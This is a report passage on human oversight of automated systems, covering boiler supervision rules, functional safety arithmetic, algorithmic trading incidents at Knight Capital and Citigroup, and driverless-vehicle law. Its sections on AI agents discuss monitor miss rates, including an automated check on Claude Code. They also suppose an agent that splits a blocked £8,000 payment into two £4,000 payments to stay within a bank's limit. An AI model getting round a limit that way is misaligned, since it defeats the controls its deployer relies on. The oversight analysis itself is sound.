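| Remote monitoring | Visits at least every 24 hours | Advanced controls, and a trained person watching from a control room. If the connection fails, an alarm sounds |
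| Continuous remote monitoring | Visits at least every 72 hours | The system also checks the water chemistry at least daily. If the connection fails, the boiler shuts down |

A boiler running all year under the last arrangement would need about 122 visits instead of 8,760 hours of attendance. The guidance calls this arrangement extremely rare, because risk assessments tend to uncover unforeseen problems and the monitoring equipment is expensive.

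Owners who leave a boiler unattended must meet extensive requirements for its controls and testing. New boilers need two low-water limiters that are mechanically and electrically independent, so that one fault cannot disable both. A power cut to the water-level or burner controls must shut the boiler down. A competent operator must normally test the level limiters every week and log the result under their own name. If a limiter fails the test, the boiler must stay off until someone repairs and retests the limiter.

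The law also requires a Competent Person, usually a specialist organisation, to examine the boiler periodically. This organisation must be sufficiently independent of the people who run the boiler. Its engineers examine the boiler stripped down and then in operation. If they set a deadline for a repair and the owner misses it, the owner must not use the boiler. The owner can hire contractors for any of this work but remains legally responsible for it.

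These rules require different skills of different people. The competent operator has passed an assessed training course and knows the boiler on that site. The person who responds to alarms may need to know only something like "If this red light comes on press this red button" and whom to call. Only a competent operator may restart a boiler that has locked itself out, and only after finding the cause. An operator must also be present whenever the boiler warms up from cold, however advanced its controls.

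Germany and Austria have similar time limits but involve the authorities more. The European standard for this type of boiler, iTeh Standards' *Shell Boilers*, requires equipment that cuts off and locks the energy supply when the boiler exceeds its limits, and includes recommendations for running 24 or 72 hours without human intervention. Bosch, a German manufacturer, designs its large boilers to run for up to 72 hours without constant supervision, provided the owner maintains the water quality and has the boiler inspected regularly. In the German state of Hesse, the owner of a high-risk boiler needs a permit that covers how it will be operated, according to the public services database FIM-Portal. A report by the inspection company TÜV SÜD assesses a single gas-fired boiler, housed in a container and producing 1.5 tonnes of steam an hour, which the owner wanted permission to run for 72 hours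 at a time.

Austria's statute, reproduced by the legal website JUSLINE, still requires a boiler attendant to be constantly present as a rule, but lets them leave an automated boiler as far as safety allows. Some places, including Massachusetts, Minnesota and Ontario, also still license boiler operators. There, the state checks the operator's competence directly, whereas in the UK the employer has to judge it, and the industry's certificates are recommended but not compulsory.

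### Functional safety: competence before and after the machine runs

The weekly test relies on the limiter having been a good one to begin with. Engineers address this through functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly when something goes wrong. The International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process industries such as chemicals and oil refining. The Combustion Engineering Association's guidance applies IEC 61508 to new boiler safety systems.

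The basic unit is the safety function, such as cutting off a boiler's burner when the water falls below a set level. This function needs a sensor to measure the water level, a logic unit to determine whether it is too low, and a valve to stop the fuel. If any of the three fails, the function fails. Designers work out how much risk the function has to remove, then give it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that the machine rarely needs, each SIL corresponds to a range for the average probability that the function will fail when needed. The range is 0.01 to 0.1 for SIL 1, 0.001 to 0.01 for SIL 2, and ten times lower for each further level.

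Both standards require competence from everyone whose work affects the function, at every stage of its life:

- Whoever specifies it must understand the process well enough to choose the right limit and the right response.
- Whoever installs it must fit it as designed. A water probe that reaches a few centimetres too far down will trip the burner too late.
- Whoever tests it must know what a hidden fault looks like and how to reveal it.
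- Whoever modifies it must work out what else the change affects before making it.

Both standards require an organisation to judge each person's training, knowledge and experience against the particular task, rather than specifying a licence. The organisation has to ask for more where the consequences are worse or the design is new. IEC 61511 also requires an assessment by a team that includes at least one senior, competent person from outside the project. Automation does not reduce the need for training, and the Combustion Engineering Association expects employers to reconsider what competence they need whenever they add automation or remote supervision.

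### How testing keeps a limiter safe

A limiter can break without anyone noticing, because the boiler runs normally until the day the water runs low. The simplest estimate of the risk, for a single device, is

PFDavg ≈ λDU × T/2

PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand, λDU is the rate of dangerous undetected failures, and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a fault can arise at any point between tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval.

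For example, a limiter might have 10⁻⁶ dangerous undetected failures an hour, or about one in 114 years. If someone tests it every year (8,760 hours), the average probability that it fails when needed is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0044, which is in the SIL 2 range. If nobody tests it for ten years, the probability is about 0.044, which is only SIL 1. If the water drops dangerously low once every five years, the limiter would fail to respond about once in 1,100 years with yearly tests and about once in 110 years with a ten-year gap.

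The quality of the test also matters. Suppose a hurried tester misses a fifth of the dangerous faults, which then stay hidden until an overhaul after ten years. The probability becomes 0.8 × 0.0044 + 0.2 × 0.044, or about 0.012, and the limiter drops to SIL 1 even though it is tested every year. The attendant's duty of competence has therefore largely become a duty to test the limiter properly and on schedule, which an owner can neglect for years without any visible effect.

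The same arithmetic explains why two limiters are required and why they must be independent. If two of these devices fail independently and someone tests both every year, the probability that both have failed is about 0.000026. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, such as scale building up on both probes, that probability rises about 18-fold, to about 0.00046.

Engineers who plan safety systems commonly assume that a trained operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm about one time in ten. That figure is a planning assumption rather than a measurement, but as a rough comparison, a limiter at 0.0044 would be more than 20 times as reliable as the attendant. The Combustion Engineering Association's guidance gives no accident rates for attended and unattended boilers, so its case for leaving a boiler unattended rests on the reliability of the equipment.

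Attendants also notice problems that no sensor has been fitted to detect. The guidance treats a dangerous build-up of natural gas as unlikely in a modern boiler house partly because people visit regularly, and it calls for gas detectors where the gas has too little smell for attendants to notice a leak. Limiters now perform the attendant's most urgent task, but the visits continue because nobody has listed and automated all the other tasks.

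### Machines that move and learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 extends the approach used for boilers to machines that drive themselves or use machine learning. It replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The published text gives 14 January, but a later correction changed the date, as a table of the changes by the consultancy IBF Solutions shows.

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as machinery that can carry out its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. A driverless forklift in a warehouse is an example. Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", which lets a person check on it remotely from time to time. The regulation limits what that person, the supervisor, can do:

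- The supervisor can stop the forklift, start it, or move it to a safe position, but cannot otherwise drive it.
- They can do these things only when they can see the forklift and its working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working.
- The forklift must alert them to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need their intervention.
- If the supervisory function is not active, the forklift cannot operate.

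The forklift must still protect people by itself when it carries out a remote command. If the supervisor presses "start" without noticing a colleague behind a pallet, the forklift has to detect the colleague and stay still. The manufacturer must enclose the forklift's working area or equip the forklift to detect people and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment shows that both are needed.

This monitoring duty takes into account the weaknesses of people who monitor. The regulation directs manufacturers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", the task that Baum and colleagues expect people to do worst. Under the regulation, emergency stop devices may back up other safeguards but not replace them. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a way to stop a high-risk system but contains no comparable warning against relying on that stop function.

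The regulation sets no standard of competence for the supervisor. The manufacturer must tell buyers about any training that users need, and general workplace safety law requires the employer to provide that training. The supervisor may therefore need less skill than a forklift driver, since the machine makes most of the decisions that a driver would.

Stricter rules apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. For example, a forklift could learn faster routes through the warehouse as long as it didn't pass closer to people.

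According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The regulation does not define self-evolving behaviour, so it is unclear whether the term covers a camera system that learned to recognise people in the factory but no longer changes. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, argues that it covers most machine learning components, because training makes their behaviour hard to predict even if they have stopped learning. Intertek would gain business from that reading, but the argument is reasonable. A buyer cannot tell by inspecting a model that has stopped learning how it will react to a person carrying a mirror, so the model needs testing as much as one that keeps learning.

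### How the Digital Omnibus separated machines from the AI Act

Until July 2026, an AI safety component in a machine was due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI then moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Section B covers products for which lawmakers write the AI requirements into the sector's own law. Only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery.

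The European Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by lawmakers. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight under Article 14, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the acts contain. In the meantime, machines must meet the safety requirements already in the regulation.

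The list of rules to carry over omits Article 26, the deployer's duty to appoint competent overseers. The manufacturer of an AI-guided press will have to make oversight possible, but the factory that buys it will apparently have no equivalent duty under either law. As worded, the change also removes the AI literacy duty for such systems. General workplace safety law still requires the factory to train people to use its machines, but it was not written with automation bias in mind.

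Industry welcomed the move. *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that a typical smaller manufacturer will save up to €600,000 in the first year because it won't need two separate assessments. The association complains that medical devices did not get the same treatment, so makers of diagnostic software still face both sets of rules. EDRi's *AI Omnibus deal* opposes the change for machinery because it replaces the AI Act's common rules with sector rules. Sector regulators know more about presses and forklifts, but they may treat oversight as a matter of good design and overlook the person who has to carry it out.

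### Which AI agents resemble a boiler

An owner can leave a boiler unattended because it has a known safe state, instruments can measure the quantities that matter, and engineers know roughly how often its limiters fail. AI agents vary widely in how far they share these features.

| | Office agent | Medical agent | Financial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop safely? | Yes, if it is drafting letters. Not if it has moved half of a customer database | Seldom, because a patient may need the treatment | Often, if it is making payments. Not if it holds investments that are losing value |
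| Can a device measure its limits? | Yes for the number of emails and who receives them, but not for whether they are true | Yes for drugs, doses and test results, but not for what a patient leaves out | Yes for amounts and payees, but not for whether advice suits the customer |
| Can anyone estimate how often it fails? | Yes for matching invoices, hardly for negotiating a contract | Yes for a single diagnosis with an agreed answer, hardly for a whole consultation | Yes for misread figures, hardly for financial planning |

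Shutting down is not safe for every boiler either, because coal or wood on the grate stays hot. Austria requires proof that this stored heat cannot boil away too much of the water. The *Betriebsregeln für Dampfkessel ohne ständige Beaufsichtigung*, operating rules in the government's legal database (RIS), allow engineers to prove this for a shell boiler by running it at full load, cutting off the heating and the water supply, and checking that the gases cool below 400°C in time.

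A patient who depends on blood pressure tablets is in a similar position. If the renewal agent stops, the patient eventually runs out, so stopping is safe only if a doctor can take over before then. The clinic could work out how long it has, as the boiler engineers do. A doctor has a week if the patient has seven days of tablets left, but almost no time if the patient asks on the last day. The clinic would need enough doctors on call to handle last-day requests, and it should test this by switching the agent off for a day.

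Safe states also differ in whom they protect. A boiler that shuts down is safer for everyone nearby. A lending agent that refuses every doubtful application protects the lender, but the translator with the misread bank statements still goes without a loan. An agent that freezes a bank account on suspicion of fraud may leave an innocent customer unable to pay the rent.

Agents also need their safeguards far more often than boilers do. A boiler may need its low-water limiter once in several years, whereas the health service's agents in the earlier example attempted 20 harmful actions a day. A safeguard with a 0.0044 probability of failure would let one of these through about every 11 days. IEC 61508 accounts for this by using a different measure, dangerous failures per hour, for safety functions needed more than once a year.

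Current safeguards for agents are much weaker than boiler standards require. The automated check on Claude Code missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test, and IDx-DR missed 12.6% of patients with the eye disease it looks for. Both rates exceed the 10% maximum for SIL 1. The comparison slightly overstates the risk from IDx-DR, because a missed patient should be screened again a year later, while a missed boiler fault could cause an explosion before the next check. The people in Anthropic's test missed 86% of the dangerous commands, so a safeguard can fall well short of boiler standards and still be better than the reviewer it replaces.

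An agent's failure rate is harder to estimate than the formula implies, because λDU describes physical parts that fail at random as they age. A model does not wear out, but it may handle one kind of request badly every time, so its failure rate depends on what people ask of it. An attacker can also look for the requests it handles worst. IEC 61508 treats software faults separately for this reason and relies on disciplined development instead of a failure rate. Its 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults in any function above SIL 1.

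A deployer can still estimate failure rates by testing. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 0.44% of the time, the deployer would need to test it on about 680 representative cases and see no failures. It would have to repeat the test whenever the provider changed the model. Such testing is easy for an agent that matches invoices to orders, because a clerk can establish the right answers. For prescription renewals, doctors would first have to agree on the correct decisions in all 680 cases, and the next patient might still have a problem that none of those cases included.

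The boiler example suggests that certifying a simple limiter around the agent is more practical than certifying the agent itself. A company could let an agent pay its bills while the bank refuses any payment over £5,000 or to an account that is not on an approved list. The bank's system does not depend on the agent's reasoning, and an employee can test it every week by attempting a forbidden payment. UpDoc's maximum insulin dose works similarly. A second AI model that checks the first would be a weaker limiter because both might misread the same invoice, just as scale can cover two boiler probes at once.

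Such a limiter covers only what it can measure. The bank can tell that a payment is for £4,800 to an approved supplier, but not that the supplier never delivered the goods. To catch this, the company still needs someone who knows what it ordered, or records good enough for software to check.

Companies could also copy the rule on lockouts. When a limiter shuts down a boiler, the boiler stays off until a competent operator has found the cause. Software agents often respond to a refusal by trying another way. If the bank blocks a payment of £8,000, an agent might send two payments of £4,000, each within the limit. A lockout would stop the agent at the first refusal, and someone competent would have to find out why it had tried to pay £8,000 before switching it back on.

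## Algorithmic trading: duties on designers, testers and monitors

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital had no lockout on the software that sent its share orders to market. The software malfunctioned for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. Nobody expected a person to approve each order, because the software worked too fast. Regulators of algorithmic trading have therefore had to decide what people should be competent at when they cannot review individual actions.

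### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them. Knight's router split large customer orders ("parent orders") into smaller "child orders" and sent those to exchanges. To join a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange, Knight wrote code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which it had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.

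A counter originally stopped Power Peg once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. Starting on 27 July 2012, a technician copied the new code onto the router's eight servers in stages but missed one.

At about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system began sending staff emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer stopped sending orders when it should have. In response to 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight's engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading, and at one point removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then began running Power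 Peg too.

Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had also sold about $3.15 billion by mistake. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume, so other investors traded at distorted prices. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

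| When | What a competent person could have done | Why nobody did |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 to 2005 | Deleted Power Peg, or retested it after moving the counter | Knight had no written protocol for unused code |
| 27 July to 1 August 2012 | Checked that all eight servers had the new code | No procedure called for a second technician |
| 1 August, 8:01 to 9:30 | Read the emails and asked why the system mentioned Power Peg | Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
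| The next 45 minutes | Disconnected the router | Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system |

Knight Capital's 212 customer orders were all genuine, so a reviewer who approved each one would have found nothing wrong. Knight needed someone competent to check the software before the market opened. The SEC concluded that "a simple double-check" of the deployment could have prevented the episode. That would have been the easiest remedy, but it would have caught only that mistake. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have caught the fault whatever its cause, but Knight had no such control.

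Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. Its positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second that morning, so a connected limit might have stopped the router almost at once. Instead, senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring tool that showed no limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy.

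### American rules for firms and designers

The SEC adopted the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection. These brokers must have controls reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look like errors because of their price, size or duplication. Each broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

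The rule had already applied to Knight for a year. Knight's compliance department had listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 a Knight trading desk accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million, but Knight changed only the system involved. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing that a drafting error had left out the statement that its controls complied. The chief executive was accountable, but signed on the basis of reviews that had never examined the risk of a router malfunction.

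The market access rule concerns a firm's controls, not the skills of its programmers. FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has since added a competence-based duty for some programmers, which took effect on 30 January 2017, according to the National Law Review. Anyone primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithm that trades shares must register as a securities trader and pass the Series 57 exam. So must anyone who supervises that work day to day.

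When it approved the change, the SEC (2016) explained that a lead developer must register, as must the person on the business side who designs the strategy, but a junior developer on the team normally need not. It considered a modification significant if it changes the code in a way that affects the strategy's logic. Changing the index that a strategy follows would generally be significant, but changing the data supplier would not. FINRA's *1220. Registration Categories* exempts software that only passes whole orders to a market. Knight's router split orders, so the rule would have covered its designers.

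Laws rarely require exams for the designers of automated systems rather than for the people who review the output. But this exam would probably not have helped Knight, because it tests the same knowledge of securities rules that traditional traders need and does not test software engineering. The technician who missed the eighth server might not have had to take it, because that job involved copying code rather than designing it. The SEC's order cites no measurements to support its expectation that better-educated staff might cause fewer problems.

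### What the EU's RTS 6 requires

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), usually called RTS 6, requires a trading firm to employ enough people who understand its algorithms, its trading strategies, its legal obligations, and how to test and monitor its systems. The firm decides which skills its staff need, trains them, and regularly evaluates them, but RTS 6 sets no exam. Risk and compliance staff must also have enough authority to challenge the traders.

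Before releasing an algorithm, the firm must test it outside its live systems and set limits on what it may trade, in what amounts and on how many markets. A person appointed by senior management must authorise the release, and the firm must record who made and approved each material change. Once a year, the firm must assess its own compliance and check that its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. The firm remains fully responsible for software it buys.

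Having a person approve orders does not exempt a firm from the rules on algorithmic trading. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that trading is still algorithmic if a computer chose an order's price, timing or quantity and a trader authorised the order before it was sent. In the United States, by contrast, medical software can be exempt from regulation if a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations.

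RTS 6 appears not to have changed in 2025 or 2026, and ESMA's briefing is non-binding guidance on the existing rules. After leaving the EU, the UK kept its own version of RTS 6, which is in the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) handbook as *MiFID RTS 6*. In July 2026 the FCA proposed moving RTS 7, the companion rule for trading venues, into its handbook and revoking RTS 8, another companion rule. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA consults on equity market transparency and considers market structure developments* gives the first half of 2027 as the expected date for a final policy.

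### One order through the controls

Suppose a pension fund asks a broker in Paris to sell 200,000 shares worth €20 each. The broker's algorithm divides the €4 million order into 400 lots of 500 shares and sells them over the day. RTS 6 and ESMA's briefing identify most of the people in the table, but some of the skills are inferred from their tasks.

| Point | Control | Who must be competent, and in what |
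|---|---|---|
| Before release | The firm tests the algorithm, including in stressed markets | The designer and tester, in how the strategy could fail. The person who authorises release, in judging the results |
| Setting limits | The firm caps the price, value, volume and number of messages | Trading, risk and compliance staff, in how these shares trade and how much the firm can afford to lose |
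| The order arrives | Software checks the whole €4 million order against the limits | The trader, in recognising a mistyped order |
| The algorithm sells | Software checks each lot and keeps a running total | Nobody at that moment, so the limits must already be right |
| Monitoring | Software raises an alert within five seconds of unexpected activity | The trader in charge and an independent risk controller, in telling a fault from a busy market |
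| Emergency | A kill function cancels every unexecuted order | Whoever can use it, in knowing when to do so |
| Yearly assessment | Risk staff write a report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve | All of them, in finding risks that the existing controls do not cover |

The running total guards against the kind of fault that hit Knight. If the broker capped only single lots, at €50,000 for example, an algorithm stuck in a loop could sell millions of shares in €10,000 lots without breaching the cap. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the parent order, each child order and the running total. RTS 6 also requires a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat. When the algorithm reaches that limit, the system shuts down until a designated employee switches it back on.

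If an alert took five seconds to appear, an algorithm trading at Knight's average rate would already have made about 7,400 trades and built up $12 million of positions. If the trader then took two minutes to understand the alert and stop the algorithm, those positions would grow by nearly $300 million. A competent monitor can keep a failure from lasting 45 minutes, but only a limit set in advance can prevent heavy losses in the first few seconds. RTS 6 therefore combines a monitoring duty with an extensive configuration duty.

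The kill function cannot undo trades. Knight still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions after it stopped its router, and most of its loss came from those positions.

### Citigroup and the pop-up

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's UK securities business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but a typing error created a basket worth $444 billion. According to the FCA, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The trader tried to cancel the order, but the algorithm had already sold $1.4 billion of shares.

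The Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited* describes how the firm's system warned the trader with a single pop-up containing 711 alerts, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Of the alerts, 65 were hard blocks. The rest were soft blocks, which the trader could override without reading them, and did. A hard block on the basket's total value would have stopped the whole order, but Citigroup had none. The Independent's *Regulators fine Citigroup after £1.1bn of equities sold in 'fat-finger' error* quotes the FCA's finding that the firm's real-time monitoring was too slow to escalate internal alerts.

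At Knight nobody reviewed the orders, whereas at Citigroup a professional trader saw a pop-up warning and clicked through it, so the warning stopped none of the basket. Automatic blocks stopped more than half of it by value. Luck also helped, because the trader had chosen a slow-selling algorithm, which sold less than 1% of what it received before the cancellation took effect.

The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's banking supervisor, fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. Foot Anstey's *Enforcement Watch* notes that each fine was reduced by 30% because Citigroup settled. The failings included a breach of the UK's algorithmic trading rules, according to the law firm CMS's *FCA/PRA*. Detailed rules had been in force for years, yet a large, experienced bank still lacked the most important limit.

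### What supervisors have found since

A 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets prompted ESMA and national regulators to review firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. Most firms had built the controls into their trading, but ESMA found that practices diverged and were "not always robust". In its 2026 briefing, ESMA specifies that a trader must not be able to override a hard block, even with a colleague's consent, or get around it by splitting the order. For soft blocks, it recommends making the trader take an active step, such as entering the order's details again, which would have been harder to click through than Citigroup's pop-up.

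For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, and firms generally released new algorithms slowly, in phases. At some firms, however, compliance staff understood algorithmic trading too poorly to challenge the traders effectively, and some had a weak understanding of the controls themselves. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the vendors' simulation tests, and sometimes did not understand well how the vendors had developed them. The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations with two of the firms to make sure they improved.

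These reviews show that most firms have the required controls, but they don't measure how much harm those controls prevent. The FCA worked mainly from firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data requests and meetings. Neither regulator published a rate of trading errors or compared algorithms with human traders.

### What AI agents can borrow from trading

Hard limits transfer well to agents that handle money or countable things. Suppose an online shop lets an agent refund up to £100 per request. A fault could make the agent refund the same customer 300 times without exceeding that limit, so the shop also needs limits on total refunds per customer and per day, and a lockout after several identical refunds. All these limits need regular testing.

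Controlled release also transfers, though less completely. Some trading firms begin with small pilot trades that staff examine closely, and many treat an old algorithm as new when they move it to another market. A clinic could likewise start its renewal agent on one drug, have doctors check every renewal, and then repeat this for the next drug. But a short pilot would reveal less in a clinic, because a bad prescription may do no visible harm for weeks, whereas a bad trade is often obvious within minutes. Short pilots also miss most rare faults, as sampled review does.

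The rules on changes to trading systems would be useful to almost any deployer of AI agents. ESMA suggests that firms consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component or replacing an outside provider, and warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A deployer could likewise consider new tests after updating the underlying model, editing the agent's instructions or adding tools. It could also have a second person confirm that every running copy of the agent received the change, which Knight failed to do.

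Trading rules are harder to apply to AI agents that can act in more ways than a trading algorithm can. An order consists of a few fields, such as the share, price, quantity and time, and a firm can set a numerical limit on most of them. Such limits would not stop an AI agent doing office work from promising a customer a warranty that the company does not offer.

ESMA notes that trading firms already use AI, including generative AI, to produce signals that conventional algorithms turn into orders. Firms can limit the orders even if they cannot fully explain the signals. RTS 6 does not specifically address AI. The EU's AI Act does not currently classify AI trading as high-risk, so its requirement for competent overseers will not apply. Financial supervisors have begun to address AI agents in separate guidance.

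FINRA also assumes in its rule that somebody designed the algorithm's logic and can tell when it changes. A developer can read conventional code and see that a certain price triggers a sale, but nobody can read a large language model's billions of numerical parameters that way, and the model's provider may change them without involving the broker. If an outside company alone designed an algorithm, FINRA requires the broker to register only the person who monitors the algorithm's performance, not a designer. A broker trading through an agent built on another company's model might therefore employ nobody who has passed the exam and can explain why the agent sold.

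Readable code does not protect a firm unless someone reviews it. Knight's programmers could have read Power Peg at any time in the nine years after they stopped using it. A duty to review old code before reusing its flag would have protected the firm better than an exam its designers had passed years earlier.

Trading firms also have a stronger reason to be careful than most deployers. Knight's trading loss was about 38 times its penalty, and the firm knew about it the same morning. An employer whose recruitment agent rejects good applicants may lose little and never find out, so its regulator cannot rely on the employer's self-interest to keep the agent's limits tight.

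## Driverless vehicles: who holds the driver's duties

Road law relies heavily on drivers. Most have good reason to take care, because a careless driver risks injury, a fine, a driving ban and sometimes prison. The state tests people before it lets them drive, and they must then watch the road, obey signs and police officers, and stop after a crash. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since 2022 an amendment has let an automated driving system meet that requirement if it complies with national law.

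When a vehicle has no driver, lawmakers have to give the driver's duties to someone else. Germany gives some of them to a qualified engineer on call, the UK gives most of them to companies, and California relies on the permits it grants to manufacturers.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving lets driverless vehicles use public roads in approved areas. International rules at the time still called for a responsible person, as Simmons & Simmons' *New German draft law on autonomous driving* explains, so the law created the role of technical supervisor, who must be a human being, not a company. The supervisor can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres from outside it, but does not have to watch it constantly and does not steer it. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) lists "no remote driving"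 among the law's starting points, and remote driving now has its own rules.

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks a driverless minibus's lane, and the minibus can pass only by crossing a solid white line. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service, sets out what the minibus must do. It first enters a "minimal-risk state" by stopping in the safest place available and switching on its hazard lights. It then suggests manoeuvres to a human supervisor and sends the data needed to judge them. The supervisor can approve one, but if the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the minibus must refuse and remain stopped.

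The detailed rules are in an ordinance, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022). A technical supervisor must have:

- a degree or state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering
- training from the manufacturer on the vehicle in question
- a driving licence for that class of vehicle
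- a record that shows they are reliable, which rules out anyone with more than three penalty points

Supervisors can use assistants who have at least three years' experience in transport or the motor trade. The manufacturer must retrain these assistants every year and test them on simulated breakdowns.

An engineering degree should help someone work out why a minibus has stopped, but it is weaker evidence that they can judge from a camera image whether it is safe to cross a solid line. The assistants' yearly test seems closer to the job, but the ordinance does not set a yearly interval for the supervisor's training.

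The supervisor must also find out why a vehicle entered the minimal-risk state, and whether it needed to, before letting it continue. This resembles the lockout rule for boilers. If a defect caused the stop, the supervisor must take over the driving manually until the defect is repaired. A stopped vehicle that endangers traffic must leave the road at once, and the supervisor then investigates using the stored data.

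The vehicle's registered keeper, typically the company that runs the fleet, has other duties. The keeper appoints the supervisor and arranges a full inspection every 90 days and a daily check that starts with a test drive. The federal motor authority, the KBA, approves the vehicle and must approve later changes before anyone uses them. A separate authority approves the area where the vehicle may drive.

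In *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), the trade association Bitkom calls the fixed 90-day inspection disproportionate because the vehicles continuously diagnose their own faults. It also wants to let companies act as technical supervisor. That would make it easier to staff a large fleet around the clock, but no individual engineer would have to answer for a decision to restart a vehicle.

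Compensation for a crash comes mainly from the keeper rather than the supervisor. The keeper is liable without fault, and an injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The law doubled the maximum liability for personal injury to €10 million when an automated driving function causes the harm. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, German law presumes that a driver who causes harm was at fault, but does not presume this of a supervisor. An injured cyclist who sues the supervisor must therefore show negligence. The keeper must also insure the supervisor (Library of Congress, 2021).

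Germany's arrangement is detailed but almost untested. The KBA told the research service in April 2026 that no vehicle in the country held an operating permit of this kind. Many cities have trials, but these require a technical supervisor to be on site and monitor constantly. They therefore provide little evidence of how well an on-call engineer would protect people.

### The UK's standard for the driving

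The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 starts with how well the vehicle drives. A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling or monitoring it. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic rules. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles for applying the test. The principles must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to become safer overall.

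The wording echoes existing law, under which people drive carelessly if their driving falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. But courts apply that standard to a person's driving on a particular occasion, so a driver who runs a red light can be guilty of careless driving even after 30 faultless years. A vehicle can pass the self-driving test even though it will occasionally make a mistake.

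The standard is also higher than average human driving, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers crash half as often as the average driver. A vehicle that crashed 30% less often than the average driver would make the roads safer but still fall short of the standard. Crash records do not identify the careful drivers, so officials will have to estimate how well careful drivers drive.

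The Act divides the driver's duties among three parties:

- The authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is answerable for how the vehicle drives. It must keep the vehicle up to the standard after sale, and have good repute, enough money and the ability to do the job.
- A licensed operator is responsible for journeys with nobody in charge on board, such as driverless taxi rides. It must detect problems during a journey and respond to them.
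- A user in charge is a person in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving. They cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself.

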